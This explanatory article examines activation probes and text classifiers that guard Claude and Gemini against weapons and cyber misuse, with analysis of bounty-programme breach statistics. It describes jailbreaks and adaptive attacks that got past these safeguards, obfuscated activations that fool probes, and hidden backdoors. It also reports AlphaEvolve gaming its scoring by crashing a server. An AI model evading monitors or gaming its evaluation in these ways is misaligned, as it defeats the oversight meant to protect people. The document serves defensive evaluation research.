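The usual loss for a classifier with two labels is binary cross-entropy. If the probe gives a probability of harm p at a token, the loss is −log p in a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) in a harmless one.

Suppose a user asks about a branch of chemistry, and the training data contains two replies that open with the same 100 harmless tokens. One reply stays harmless. The other goes on to give forbidden instructions, so its whole exchange has the label "harmful". Activations depend only on the tokens so far, which means they are identical throughout the shared opening, and the probe has to give both replies the same p there. The combined loss at each of these tokens is

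−log p − log(1 − p)

The combined loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.39. The opening is harmless, so a low value such as p = 0.02 would be a better answer, but it would raise the loss to 3.93. Ordinary training therefore pushes the probe towards treating harmless openings as suspicious.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving each token a weight that depends on its averaged logit:

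w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

This formula is called a softmax. The denominator sums over all scored tokens in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The number τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest logits, and the researchers set it to 1. The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the losses at its tokens.

The effect is easiest to follow in an exchange with only two scored positions, one in the opening and one near the end:

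| Exchange | z̄ in the opening | z̄ near the end | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, caught near the end | −4 | 4 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmful, missed | −4 | −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless, not flagged | −4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, flagged near the end | −4 | 4 | 2.02 | 4.02 |

With equal weights, the ideal result in the first row has the same loss as the false alarm in the last row. With softmax weights, the loss for the ideal result falls almost to zero, because the opening gets only 0.03% of the weight. The loss for the false alarm doubles, which suits a system where one flag can end the reply.

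Softmax weighting works only once the logits differ between the harmful and harmless parts of an exchange. While the logits are alike, the weights are equal and the problem with shared openings remains. Softmax weighting and averaging each reduced the number of successful attacks. The two together worked best, and they also did better than training on the highest score so far in each reply, an approach from Anthropic's first system.

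### Results on recorded attacks

The researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to compare it directly with text classifiers. They used about a quarter of their exchange data because using more did not improve the results. The labels were probabilities from a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, although yes-or-no labels worked about as well. They compared the probe with two exchange classifiers: a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and a smaller one based on an internal model about a third of the size.

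The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. These red-teamers had all tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat.

The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, or roughly 100 exchanges. It did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one. Using activations from fewer layers made it worse. These results are much better than those of the jailbreak probes on open models, but the comparison is only rough because this probe was trained to detect just one area of harm, with a large amount of data written for that purpose.

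Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, though they give no figures. The equal refusal rate on WildChat doesn't reflect this difference because WildChat is a general collection. A probe set to refuse 0.1% of its conversations may refuse a much larger share of a chemist's. If the researchers had set the thresholds using harmless scientific requests instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and would probably have let more attacks through.

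Anthropic deliberately blocks some legitimate scientific questions. It says the updated biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless.

The scoring rule counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged the exchange at any point, even if most of the harmful answer had already appeared. The researchers acknowledge that this may underestimate the success rate of attacks, which would make all the detectors look better than they were.

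The attacks were also recorded in advance, so nobody had adapted them to get past this probe. If the red-teamers were attacking systems guarded by text classifiers, as in Anthropic's earlier tests, the recordings would include attacks adapted to text classifiers but none to probes, which would favour the probe.

### Why the probe and classifier work well together

The researchers then combined detectors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their logits:

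z = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂

The probe and the larger text classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped much less, although both read the full text of the exchange.

The likely reason is that the text classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each detector's logit is the correct value plus an error, and the errors of both detectors have variance v. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, the error of a simple average has variance

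v(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9, but 30% when it is 0.4. These values are only illustrations, but they fit the relatively low agreement between the probe's and the larger text classifier's rankings of the attacks.

It is less clear that the difference comes from using activations. The probe used the activations of Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers were built on smaller models. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might also have made different mistakes from the Haiku classifier. The researchers used such a classifier to label the probe's training data but did not include it in this comparison. Running it would take far more compute than running a probe, so the probe has a practical advantage whether or not the difference comes from using activations.

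The result is also slightly too favourable because Cunningham and colleagues chose α for each pair by minimising successful attacks on the test set rather than on separate data. The bias is probably small, since they adjusted only one number per pair and tuned every pair the same way. Equal weights were also close to the best choice for the probe and the larger classifier.

### The deployed system

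The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its probe uses that model's activations. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

For example, if the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the classifier's logit outweighs the probe's and the result is −0.6. If the classifier's logit is only −2, the result is 0.75, and the exchange still looks more likely to be harmful than harmless.

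The text classifier can correct the probe's false alarms, which should help with the harmless scientific requests that the probe tends to flag. It can't correct the probe's misses, because exchanges that score below the first threshold never reach it. The first threshold therefore has to be low, which is acceptable because escalating an exchange uses some computation but doesn't interrupt the user.

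Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would have continued normally. Because the probe screens traffic first, the system uses much less compute than running a text classifier on every exchange.

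Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original system's 0.38%. A later version of the original system, with separate input and output classifiers, refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop from that version is about a third. The two systems between that version and the final one refused less than the final one, with rates of 0.038% for the single exchange classifier and 0.036% for a cascade of two text classifiers. These figures come from different periods, and those for the older systems cover only the first week after deployment, so small differences may reflect changes in what users were asking.

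Anthropic measured the share of all traffic that the system flagged. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so none of the rates show how many refusals were mistakes. If 100 in every million exchanges were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 refusals per million could be correct.

The cascade of two text classifiers was originally the paper's main result. In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues call it the production system and present probes only as an exploration of methods that use less compute.

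#### Gaps in coverage

A detector protects only the conversations it runs on. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were, so they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

A much larger gap came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had not covered exchanges with its contractors for 11 months.

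Other gaps are intentional. Anthropic said in its February 2026 Risk Report that it exempted some vetted users who needed the blocked information for their work. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions.

### Four systems and 21 serious breaches

Anthropic ran a bounty programme that paid red-teamers to attack the final system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious breach, an attack that worked on more than five of the eight forbidden questions. The person who found it reported spending 30 hours on the attack. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system was the most robust of the four they tested.

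The breach rates are in that order, but they come from very few breaches. The table adds a 95% interval for each rate. The intervals assume that breaches follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that occur independently at a constant rate.

| System | Guarded model | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
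| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. The top of the final system's interval, 28.1, is well above the oldest system's measured rate of 18.7.

Comparing the counts directly is useful because overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. The oldest and newest systems had 14 serious breaches between them. If their true rates were equal, there would be about a 15% chance of the newest system having at most one of the 14. If the newest system were no better than the other two systems that judge whole exchanges, the chance of it having at most one breach would be about 50%.

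The three systems that judge whole exchanges had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true breach rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 4% to 5% of the time. The counts are therefore moderate evidence that judging whole exchanges made the system harder to break, but almost no evidence that adding the probe did.

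Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because the attempts were not independent. Red-teamers averaged nearly two attempts a minute on the final system, so many attempts must have been automated or slight variations on earlier ones. Variations on one idea provide much less evidence than the same number of separate ideas.

#### Changes between the tests

The conditions also changed from one system to the next. The researchers think the choice of guarded model made little difference, because in Anthropic's earlier work robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. But before testing the last two systems, they also changed the bounty programme in several ways:

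- They replaced four of the eight questions.
- They gave participants sample questions and the criteria for grading the answers.
- They raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paying more for attacks that worked on every question and less for those that worked on only a few.
- They stopped charging attempts against a participant's credits.

Some of these changes should have made the later tests harder to withstand, because participants with the grading criteria and a larger reward would probably produce better attacks. But free attempts could lower the measured breach rate even if the system were no stronger, because participants would have less reason to save their attempts for promising ideas. The published counts are not enough to determine which effect was larger.

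The final system also refused about 40% more traffic than the cascade of text classifiers. A detector that refuses more should normally miss fewer attacks, so the stricter setting could explain some of the difference in breaches.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the fastest discovery of a serious breach took longer on the final system than on any other. This comparison favours systems with few breaches, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if all are equally difficult. The times also rely on participants' own reports of how long they had worked.

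The bounty programme tested the complete system, so its results don't show how well the probe would withstand attack without the text classifier.

#### Universal jailbreaks

Anthropic stresses that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system. This is true if a universal jailbreak must draw answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the one serious breach worked on at least six of the eight, so it meets the general definition that Cunningham and colleagues give, which requires only a majority.

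By the same standard, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers either. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final system was tested in a similar programme with about a third as many attempts, so the absence of a universal jailbreak there is weak evidence that experts with the same tools would fail to find one.

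The researchers do not name these experts, but they thank the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group FAR.AI for testing versions of the system. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the two government bodies had tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

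The deployed classifiers have had mixed results. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, when it introduced stronger classifiers and a standing bounty programme. The programme offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Participants and outside testers found jailbreaks in private. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, but the fixes took longer than it had hoped. The report does not separate these results by classifier version.

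Later evidence suggests that human bounty hunters miss a lot. In October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared an automated red-teaming system with people who had attacked three generations of the company's biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions for each generation, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. The update doesn't say whether any of the three generations used a probe, and it gives no breach rates to compare with those from the earlier tests.

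## Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's probe, these score only prompts. The researchers trained them on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with three Gemini models prompted to classify the same text. The best probes performed almost as well overall as the best language models but made different mistakes. Google drew on the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

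### Attackers and defenders ask similar questions

People who protect computer systems need to know how attacks work, so they study past break-ins, ask a model to find weaknesses in their own code, and practise on training sites. The security experts who labelled the study's prompts classed a request to explain the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax as harmless. They classed a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, a common attack on databases, as harmful. But a student on a security course could easily ask the same question about SQL injection, and the prompt alone may not show who is asking or why. Ordinary programming requests, which are far more common than either kind of security question, also resemble requests for attack code.

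Kramár and colleagues assembled nine test sets to cover these cases. Two contain ordinary prompts, short in one set and extremely long in the other. Two contain harmless security questions, either as single prompts or as conversations. The other five contain attacks: short requests, long prompts with a harmful request inside, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks, and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had newly disguised.

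The training data was much narrower. Its 3,175 examples included only 41 malicious conversations and no long prompts or jailbreaks. The researchers set each probe's threshold using separate short prompts. The ordinary prompts in that set were unrelated to code, while the short ordinary prompts in the test were all about code. This mismatch was deliberate, because a deployed probe also receives prompts unlike those its developers had.

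### Combining the scores of 900,000 tokens

The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit, and nearly all of the text was harmless code. A probe scores every token, so whether it detects a harmful request a few dozen tokens long depends largely on the rule that combines those scores into one.

The simplest rule is the mean, which adds up the token scores s_j and divides by the number of tokens, n:

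score = (1/n) Σ_j s_j

An attention probe instead learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list of numbers, y_j. It has two learned vectors, q and v, where v gives the token's score and q gives its weight:

s_j = v·y_j

a_j = exp(q·y_j)

score = Σ_j a_j·s_j / Σ_j a_j

Anthropic used the same softmax weighting in its training loss, but here it affects the score itself. The probes in the study normally had ten pairs of q and v, called heads.

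A third rule, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, takes each head's highest token score in the prompt and adds these scores together. The probe they selected and used for most further experiments slides a ten-token window along the prompt, calculates the attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest average.

They also tested a design that Anthropic researchers had proposed in 2025. It keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half:

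E_j = 0.5·s_j + 0.5·E_{j−1}

The final score is the highest value that E reaches.

An example with one head shows how the rules differ. Suppose harmless tokens score −2, a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 6, and the probe flags any total above 0. The attention probe gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The last column shows a long, harmless prompt in which a single token scores 8 but has the same weight as the others.

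| Rule | 100 tokens, including the passage | 900,000 tokens, including the passage | 900,000 harmless tokens, one of them odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Attention weighting | 5.99 | −1.58 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Maximum of the running average | 6.00 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 6.00 | 6.00 | −1.00 |

All five rules detect the harmful passage in the short prompt. In the long prompt, the mean misses it because the passage raises the mean by only 0.0004. Attention weighting also misses it, because 899,950 harmless tokens with a weight of 1 far outweigh 50 harmful tokens with a weight of 1,000. The maximum and the running average detect the passage but also flag the harmless prompt. Only the window maximum classifies all three prompts correctly.

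A probe that scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token is more likely to raise a false alarm as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently had a one in a million chance of crossing the threshold, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. Averaging scores over a window of neighbouring tokens helps because several of them have to score high together.

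### Results on long prompts

The real probes failed in similar ways. The mean linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks. The attention probe missed 88% of them, but only 10% of the short ones. The selected probe, which was never trained on long prompts, missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long ordinary prompts.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts, although they write that it flags too much on long prompts. The probes that flagged too much were those that used a maximum. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The running average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of the harmless security conversations.

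That last result may not apply to Anthropic's deployed probe, because Anthropic trained that probe on averaged scores. Kramár and colleagues applied the running average to a simple linear probe only after training.

The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. When Kramár and colleagues tried their designs on other tasks with Gemma 2 9B, an open model, their linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81. In earlier work, ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, had reached about 0.95 on the same tasks. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Better training might improve the linear results, but averaging over a very long prompt would still dilute the signal from a short passage.

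An attention probe can handle long prompts if it trains on them, but this takes far more compute than training on short ones. A probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, and its overall error was slightly lower than the selected probe's. The window's advantage is that it achieves a similar result with short training examples.

The test suits a short window particularly well, because each long attack was one short harmful request placed before, after or within a large amount of harmless code. It provides less evidence about long documents in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually.

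### Probes and prompted models

The table compares three probes with the three prompted models. The first four rows show false alarm rates and the next five show miss rates, all in percent. The last row shows a weighted error that combines the nine rates, with most of the weight on false alarms for ordinary prompts.

| Test set | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Flash Lite | Flash | Pro |
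|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Short security questions flagged | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 55.4 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
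| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 13.5 | 20.9 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| Newly disguised requests missed | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 20.7 | 33.9 |
| Weighted error | 6.18 | 3.53 | 2.64 | 3.71 | 2.04 | 2.21 |

The selected probe missed the same share of short attacks as Flash did, but flagged about half as many short, harmless security questions. Both the attacks and the questions contain security vocabulary, so the probe did more than recognise that vocabulary. Its training data included harmless security questions of the same general kind, which gave it an advantage over the open-model probes that were misled by alarming words.

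The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues made this set of about 17,000 prompts by applying a list of published jailbreaks to the short attacks from the test. That is enough prompts to rule out chance for a gap this large. But many of them are variations on the same few hundred requests, so the result mostly shows how the detectors handle the jailbreaks on that list.

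Flash missed about half as many attacks of the other two kinds as the selected probe did. It missed 14% of multi-turn attacks and 21% of newly disguised requests, while the probe missed 26% and 42%. The probe was trained on only 41 malicious conversations and no disguised requests, so more training data might narrow both gaps. Flash could also draw on what it had learned about stories, roles and conversations to judge a prompt. Fomin's probe and prompted judge on open models also had different strengths.

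Disguised requests can also be mislabelled as harmful, because the disguise can remove the part that would have been useful to an attacker. To guard against this, the researchers had another model check that Gemini's reply was harmful. They still suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results.

Some of the smaller differences come from very few prompts. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe would have missed 7 and Flash 14, and a set of 61 harmless security conversations, of which the probe would have flagged 7 and Flash 12. These gaps could easily change with new prompts, but the gaps on multi-turn attacks and disguised requests are much more reliable.

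Pro flagged fewer security questions than Flash and missed more of every kind of attack. A probe's threshold can be adjusted, so its column of error rates applies to only one possible setting.

#### Choosing among similar probes

Training a probe starts from random values, which affect the result. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on their validation data, the prompts they used to set thresholds. For a typical design, this selection lowered the test error by 0.3 points compared with the median version, while changing from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by nearly 4 points.

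With its best random starting point, one probe design had a test error of about 1.7%, below Flash's 2.04%. Picking that starting point required seeing the test results, so this doesn't prove that probes can beat Flash. But it suggests that better validation data would help developers find stronger probes without changing the design.

The researchers also repeatedly resampled the 100 versions of each design to check which design usually performed better. The selected probe beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of the resamples. This check accounts for random variation in the starting values but not in the choice of test prompts, which matters more for the smallest test sets.

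A probe trained with the same windows but scored with a simple maximum had the lowest error, 2.50%. Compared with the selected probe, it missed fewer of the disguised requests (23% versus 42%) but flagged more of the short security questions (13% versus 7%). Kramár and colleagues chose the probe that also used windows for scoring because its results varied less from one starting point to another.

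### How the error weights affect the ranking

The weighted error is an average in which some mistakes count more than others:

weighted error = Σ_i w_i·e_i / Σ_i w_i

Here, e_i is the error rate on test set i. The stated weight w_i is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions. Flagging another 1% of the short ordinary prompts therefore raises the weighted error as much as missing another 10% of the jailbreaks or flagging another 25% of the short security questions.

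The researchers chose these weights because attacks are rare and they wanted almost no ordinary user to trigger the probe, though they were willing to flag some harmless security questions. The stated weights give the two ordinary sets 78% of the total, the five attack sets 19% and the two security sets 3%. Flash can therefore have the lowest error even though it flags one in seven short security questions and one in five harmless security conversations. A security company choosing a detector for its own staff might rank Flash much lower.

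The same weights set the probes' thresholds higher, which protects ordinary users but increases the number of missed attacks. The selected probe still flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. If 100 in a million prompts were attacks and the probe caught 91 of them, about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. The false-positive rate may be lower across all of Gemini's traffic, since these prompts were all about code, but refusing every flagged prompt would still be a poor policy. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by sending only the uncertain prompts to a language model.

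#### Two inconsistencies in the results

The published errors match, to within rounding, a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of the stated 5. The next table shows the errors recalculated with the stated weights and with equal weights for all nine test sets. It includes the probe scored with a simple maximum and, for comparison, a service with no detector, which flags nothing and misses every attack.

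| Detector | Published error | With the stated weights | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 3.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 4.1% | 12.8% |
| Window-trained probe, scored with a maximum | 2.50% | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 6.7% | 20.9% |
| No detector | 8.8% | 19.4% | 55.6% |

The figure for no detector in the first column uses the weights that match the published errors. The running-average probe had a published error of 8.63%, barely better than having no detector, and two of the MultiMax probes were far worse, at 22% and 38%.

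The second inconsistency is that Kramár and colleagues' main claim about language models is that the window-trained probe scored with a maximum outperforms all of them, but Flash and Pro both have lower published errors. With the stated weights, the probe would beat Pro but not Flash. It would beat both if all nine sets counted equally. The probes might do even better in the last two columns if the researchers reset the probes' thresholds for the new weights.

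Elsewhere, the paper describes its best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the results better. The selected probe's published error is 0.6 points higher than Flash's, but about a third of that gap comes from long ordinary prompts, where the probe flagged 10 of 812 and Flash flagged 6. The error bars for most of the methods overlap, and the researchers warn against relying on the exact order.

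### An automated search for probe designs

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then gives the model the best ones as examples for the next round. They started it from a simple attention probe and set it to minimise a weighted validation error. In one large run, it generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs.

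The final design had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the attention probe. The researchers estimated that this closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and the best possible probe. The final design also matched their best hand-built designs, beating the best of these 51% of the time in resampling, which is close to chance.

AlphaEvolve improved the probe using an approach the researchers had reached separately, which was to make it respond to the strongest local evidence in a long prompt. An early design from the run was a MultiMax probe with one extra step that combined the heads. The final design also used something like a maximum, along with more complicated steps to control which signals got through.

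The share of long attacks missed fell from 88% to 5%, but the share of known jailbreaks missed rose from 2% to 11%. The early design missed 42% of those jailbreaks. According to Kramár and colleagues, the search's score left out the jailbreaks and the long harmless prompts, so it did not penalise designs that got worse on either. They recommend tracking extra measurements that the search does not optimise, to expose this kind of decline.

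On the tasks with Gemma 2 9B, the final design did no better than the attention probe, and both had a median AUROC of about 0.98. These tasks covered subjects such as ethics and news, and the test data resembled the training data. The new designs seem to help mainly when prompts in deployment differ from those in training, especially in length.

The search also exploited weaknesses in its scoring. Some of the early progress probably came from lucky starting values, so the researchers began to test each design from several starting points. In a separate run that searched for disguised requests, AlphaEvolve sometimes got credit for crashing the server, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. Late in the search for probes, the best programs contained puzzling comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because of an instruction to suggest a crazy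 idea that nobody else would think of.

These problems took time to find and fix. The researchers describe a cycle of short runs, checks on other measurements, repairs to the scoring program and longer runs. Automation did much of the design work, but people still had to decide what counted as a good probe.

### Probes in Gemini 4 Argon

The January study used one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and did not examine replies, both of which Kramár and colleagues list as limitations. By October 2026, Google had extended its protections well beyond the study's setting.

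That month Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available, with three layers of protection against cyber and biological misuse that operate while the model is in use. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* describes them as smaller models that screen each request and its context, activation probes that look for knowledge related to a threat, and monitoring that can stop an AI agent partway through a task. Future AGI sells its own guardrails for Gemini users, so it has an interest in how people judge Google's. An Italian news report, Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, gives a similar account without using the word "probe". It describes internal components that detect inputs that appear harmless, and a third layer that monitors the model's reasoning.

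According to Future AGI, Google's launch post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), names dangerous requests disguised as harmless stories as a target of these layers. In January, the selected probe missed 42% of disguised requests, its weakest category. Argon's probes would have to be considerably better to catch most such requests alone, but another model also screens the request and its context.

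Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates how much harmful material the safeguards cover from how well they withstand jailbreaks. In both cases, it treats cybersecurity separately from chemical and biological harm. Neither Future AGI nor Punto Informatico gives an error rate for the probes or identifies their design. Both report that attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time in one test of Argon, but that test measured whether the model obeyed instructions hidden in material such as web pages and emails, not how well the probes detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks.

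## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most of the tests so far used prompts written without the particular detector in mind. A real attacker can send a prompt, see the service block it, and try something else. An adaptive attack is designed to evade a particular detector, and it may succeed even if that detector stops nearly every old attack.

Tests of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show how much more effective a jailbreak can be when attackers develop it against the safeguards they face. One outside tester sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the model complied with none of them. Red-teamers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same version of the safeguards and, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak that got the model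 to answer similar single questions.

Developers can read about published jailbreaks too, and can add them to a detector's training data. A fixed test also gives each attack a limited number of chances, whereas an attacker can keep trying. If each new idea has an independent probability p of getting through, the chance that at least one of n ideas succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts (n = 100) succeeds is 63%, so a detector that stops 99% of attacks can still fail against one persistent attacker. The chance would be lower if the attempts were variations on one idea, and could be higher if the attacker learned from each failure. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), which covered 7,826 harmful goals, found that the models stopped nearly all fixed disguises and that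 adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

### What a test has to specify

A result about adaptive attacks means little unless the paper reports what the attacker knew, how much effort they could put in, what counted as success, and whether the model's answers were useful.

An attacker's knowledge matters a great deal when the detector is a probe. An attacker who uses the model over the internet sees its replies and can often tell when a safeguard has stepped in, but doesn't see the activations or the probe's score. With copies of both the model and the probe, an attacker can privately calculate the score of any prompt.

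An attacker's effort includes time, skill and the number of attempts. Anthropic expects its cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though not to be perfect. This standard is specific enough for testers to check, unlike a general claim of robustness.

The definition of a successful attack became a public issue within days of Fable 5's release. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The safeguards should have blocked the output, but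 an attacker would have gained nothing from it.

SecurityWeek reported a similar dispute over screenshots from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic replied that the screenshots did not show a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems.

To settle arguments about how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same discovery would add nothing today, because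 every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale also accounts for the quality of the model's answers. If only some of them work and it takes an expert to tell which, the attacker still needs expertise. This makes the scale more informative than a count of blocked prompts, although Anthropic would be using it to grade its own product's failures.

### Obfuscated activations

Obfuscated activations look harmless to a detector even though the model's behaviour is harmful. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that attacks designed to evade harmfulness probes could often reduce the share of jailbreaks caught from 100% to 0% while still working 90% of the time.

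These attackers had access to the model's internals, or at least to numerical outputs from the model and the probe. Most users of a hosted model have neither, so the result doesn't predict how often they would get past the probes on Claude or Gemini. Anthropic's claim that activations are much harder to manipulate than output may still be true when attackers can only send text and read replies, but it isn't true in general.

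The experiments also show that testing against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. Similar probes had caught most attacks that used well-known jailbreaks, even though their training data included no jailbreaks, so the probes would have looked robust if they hadn't been tested against adaptive attacks.

When the model was asked to write SQL, the language used to query databases, hiding the task from the detectors made its code worse. An attacker who needs a long piece of working software may lose more by hiding than one who needs a paragraph of instructions, but a single type of task is weak evidence for this.

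The result matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has full access to its activations. A probe can't protect against people who run the model on their own computers, because they can leave it out. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can keep its probe private, but attackers can still study the model for as long as they like without anyone noticing. Bailey and colleagues found that attacks aimed at one detector sometimes fooled others, so keeping the probe private helps less than it might seem.

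Someone who plants a backdoor has even more control, because they can influence the activations during training. Bailey and colleagues found that an attacker with full control of training could hide a backdoor from the detectors they tested.

### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's cyber safeguards use activations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners received in April 2026, describes probes that monitored for three categories of cyber misuse. The probes did not block anything, so that trusted security teams could work freely.

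Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added blocking with the same two-stage design as Constitutional Classifiers++. Tests of Fable 5 therefore measure the combined effect of the probe, the text classifier and the model's own refusals.

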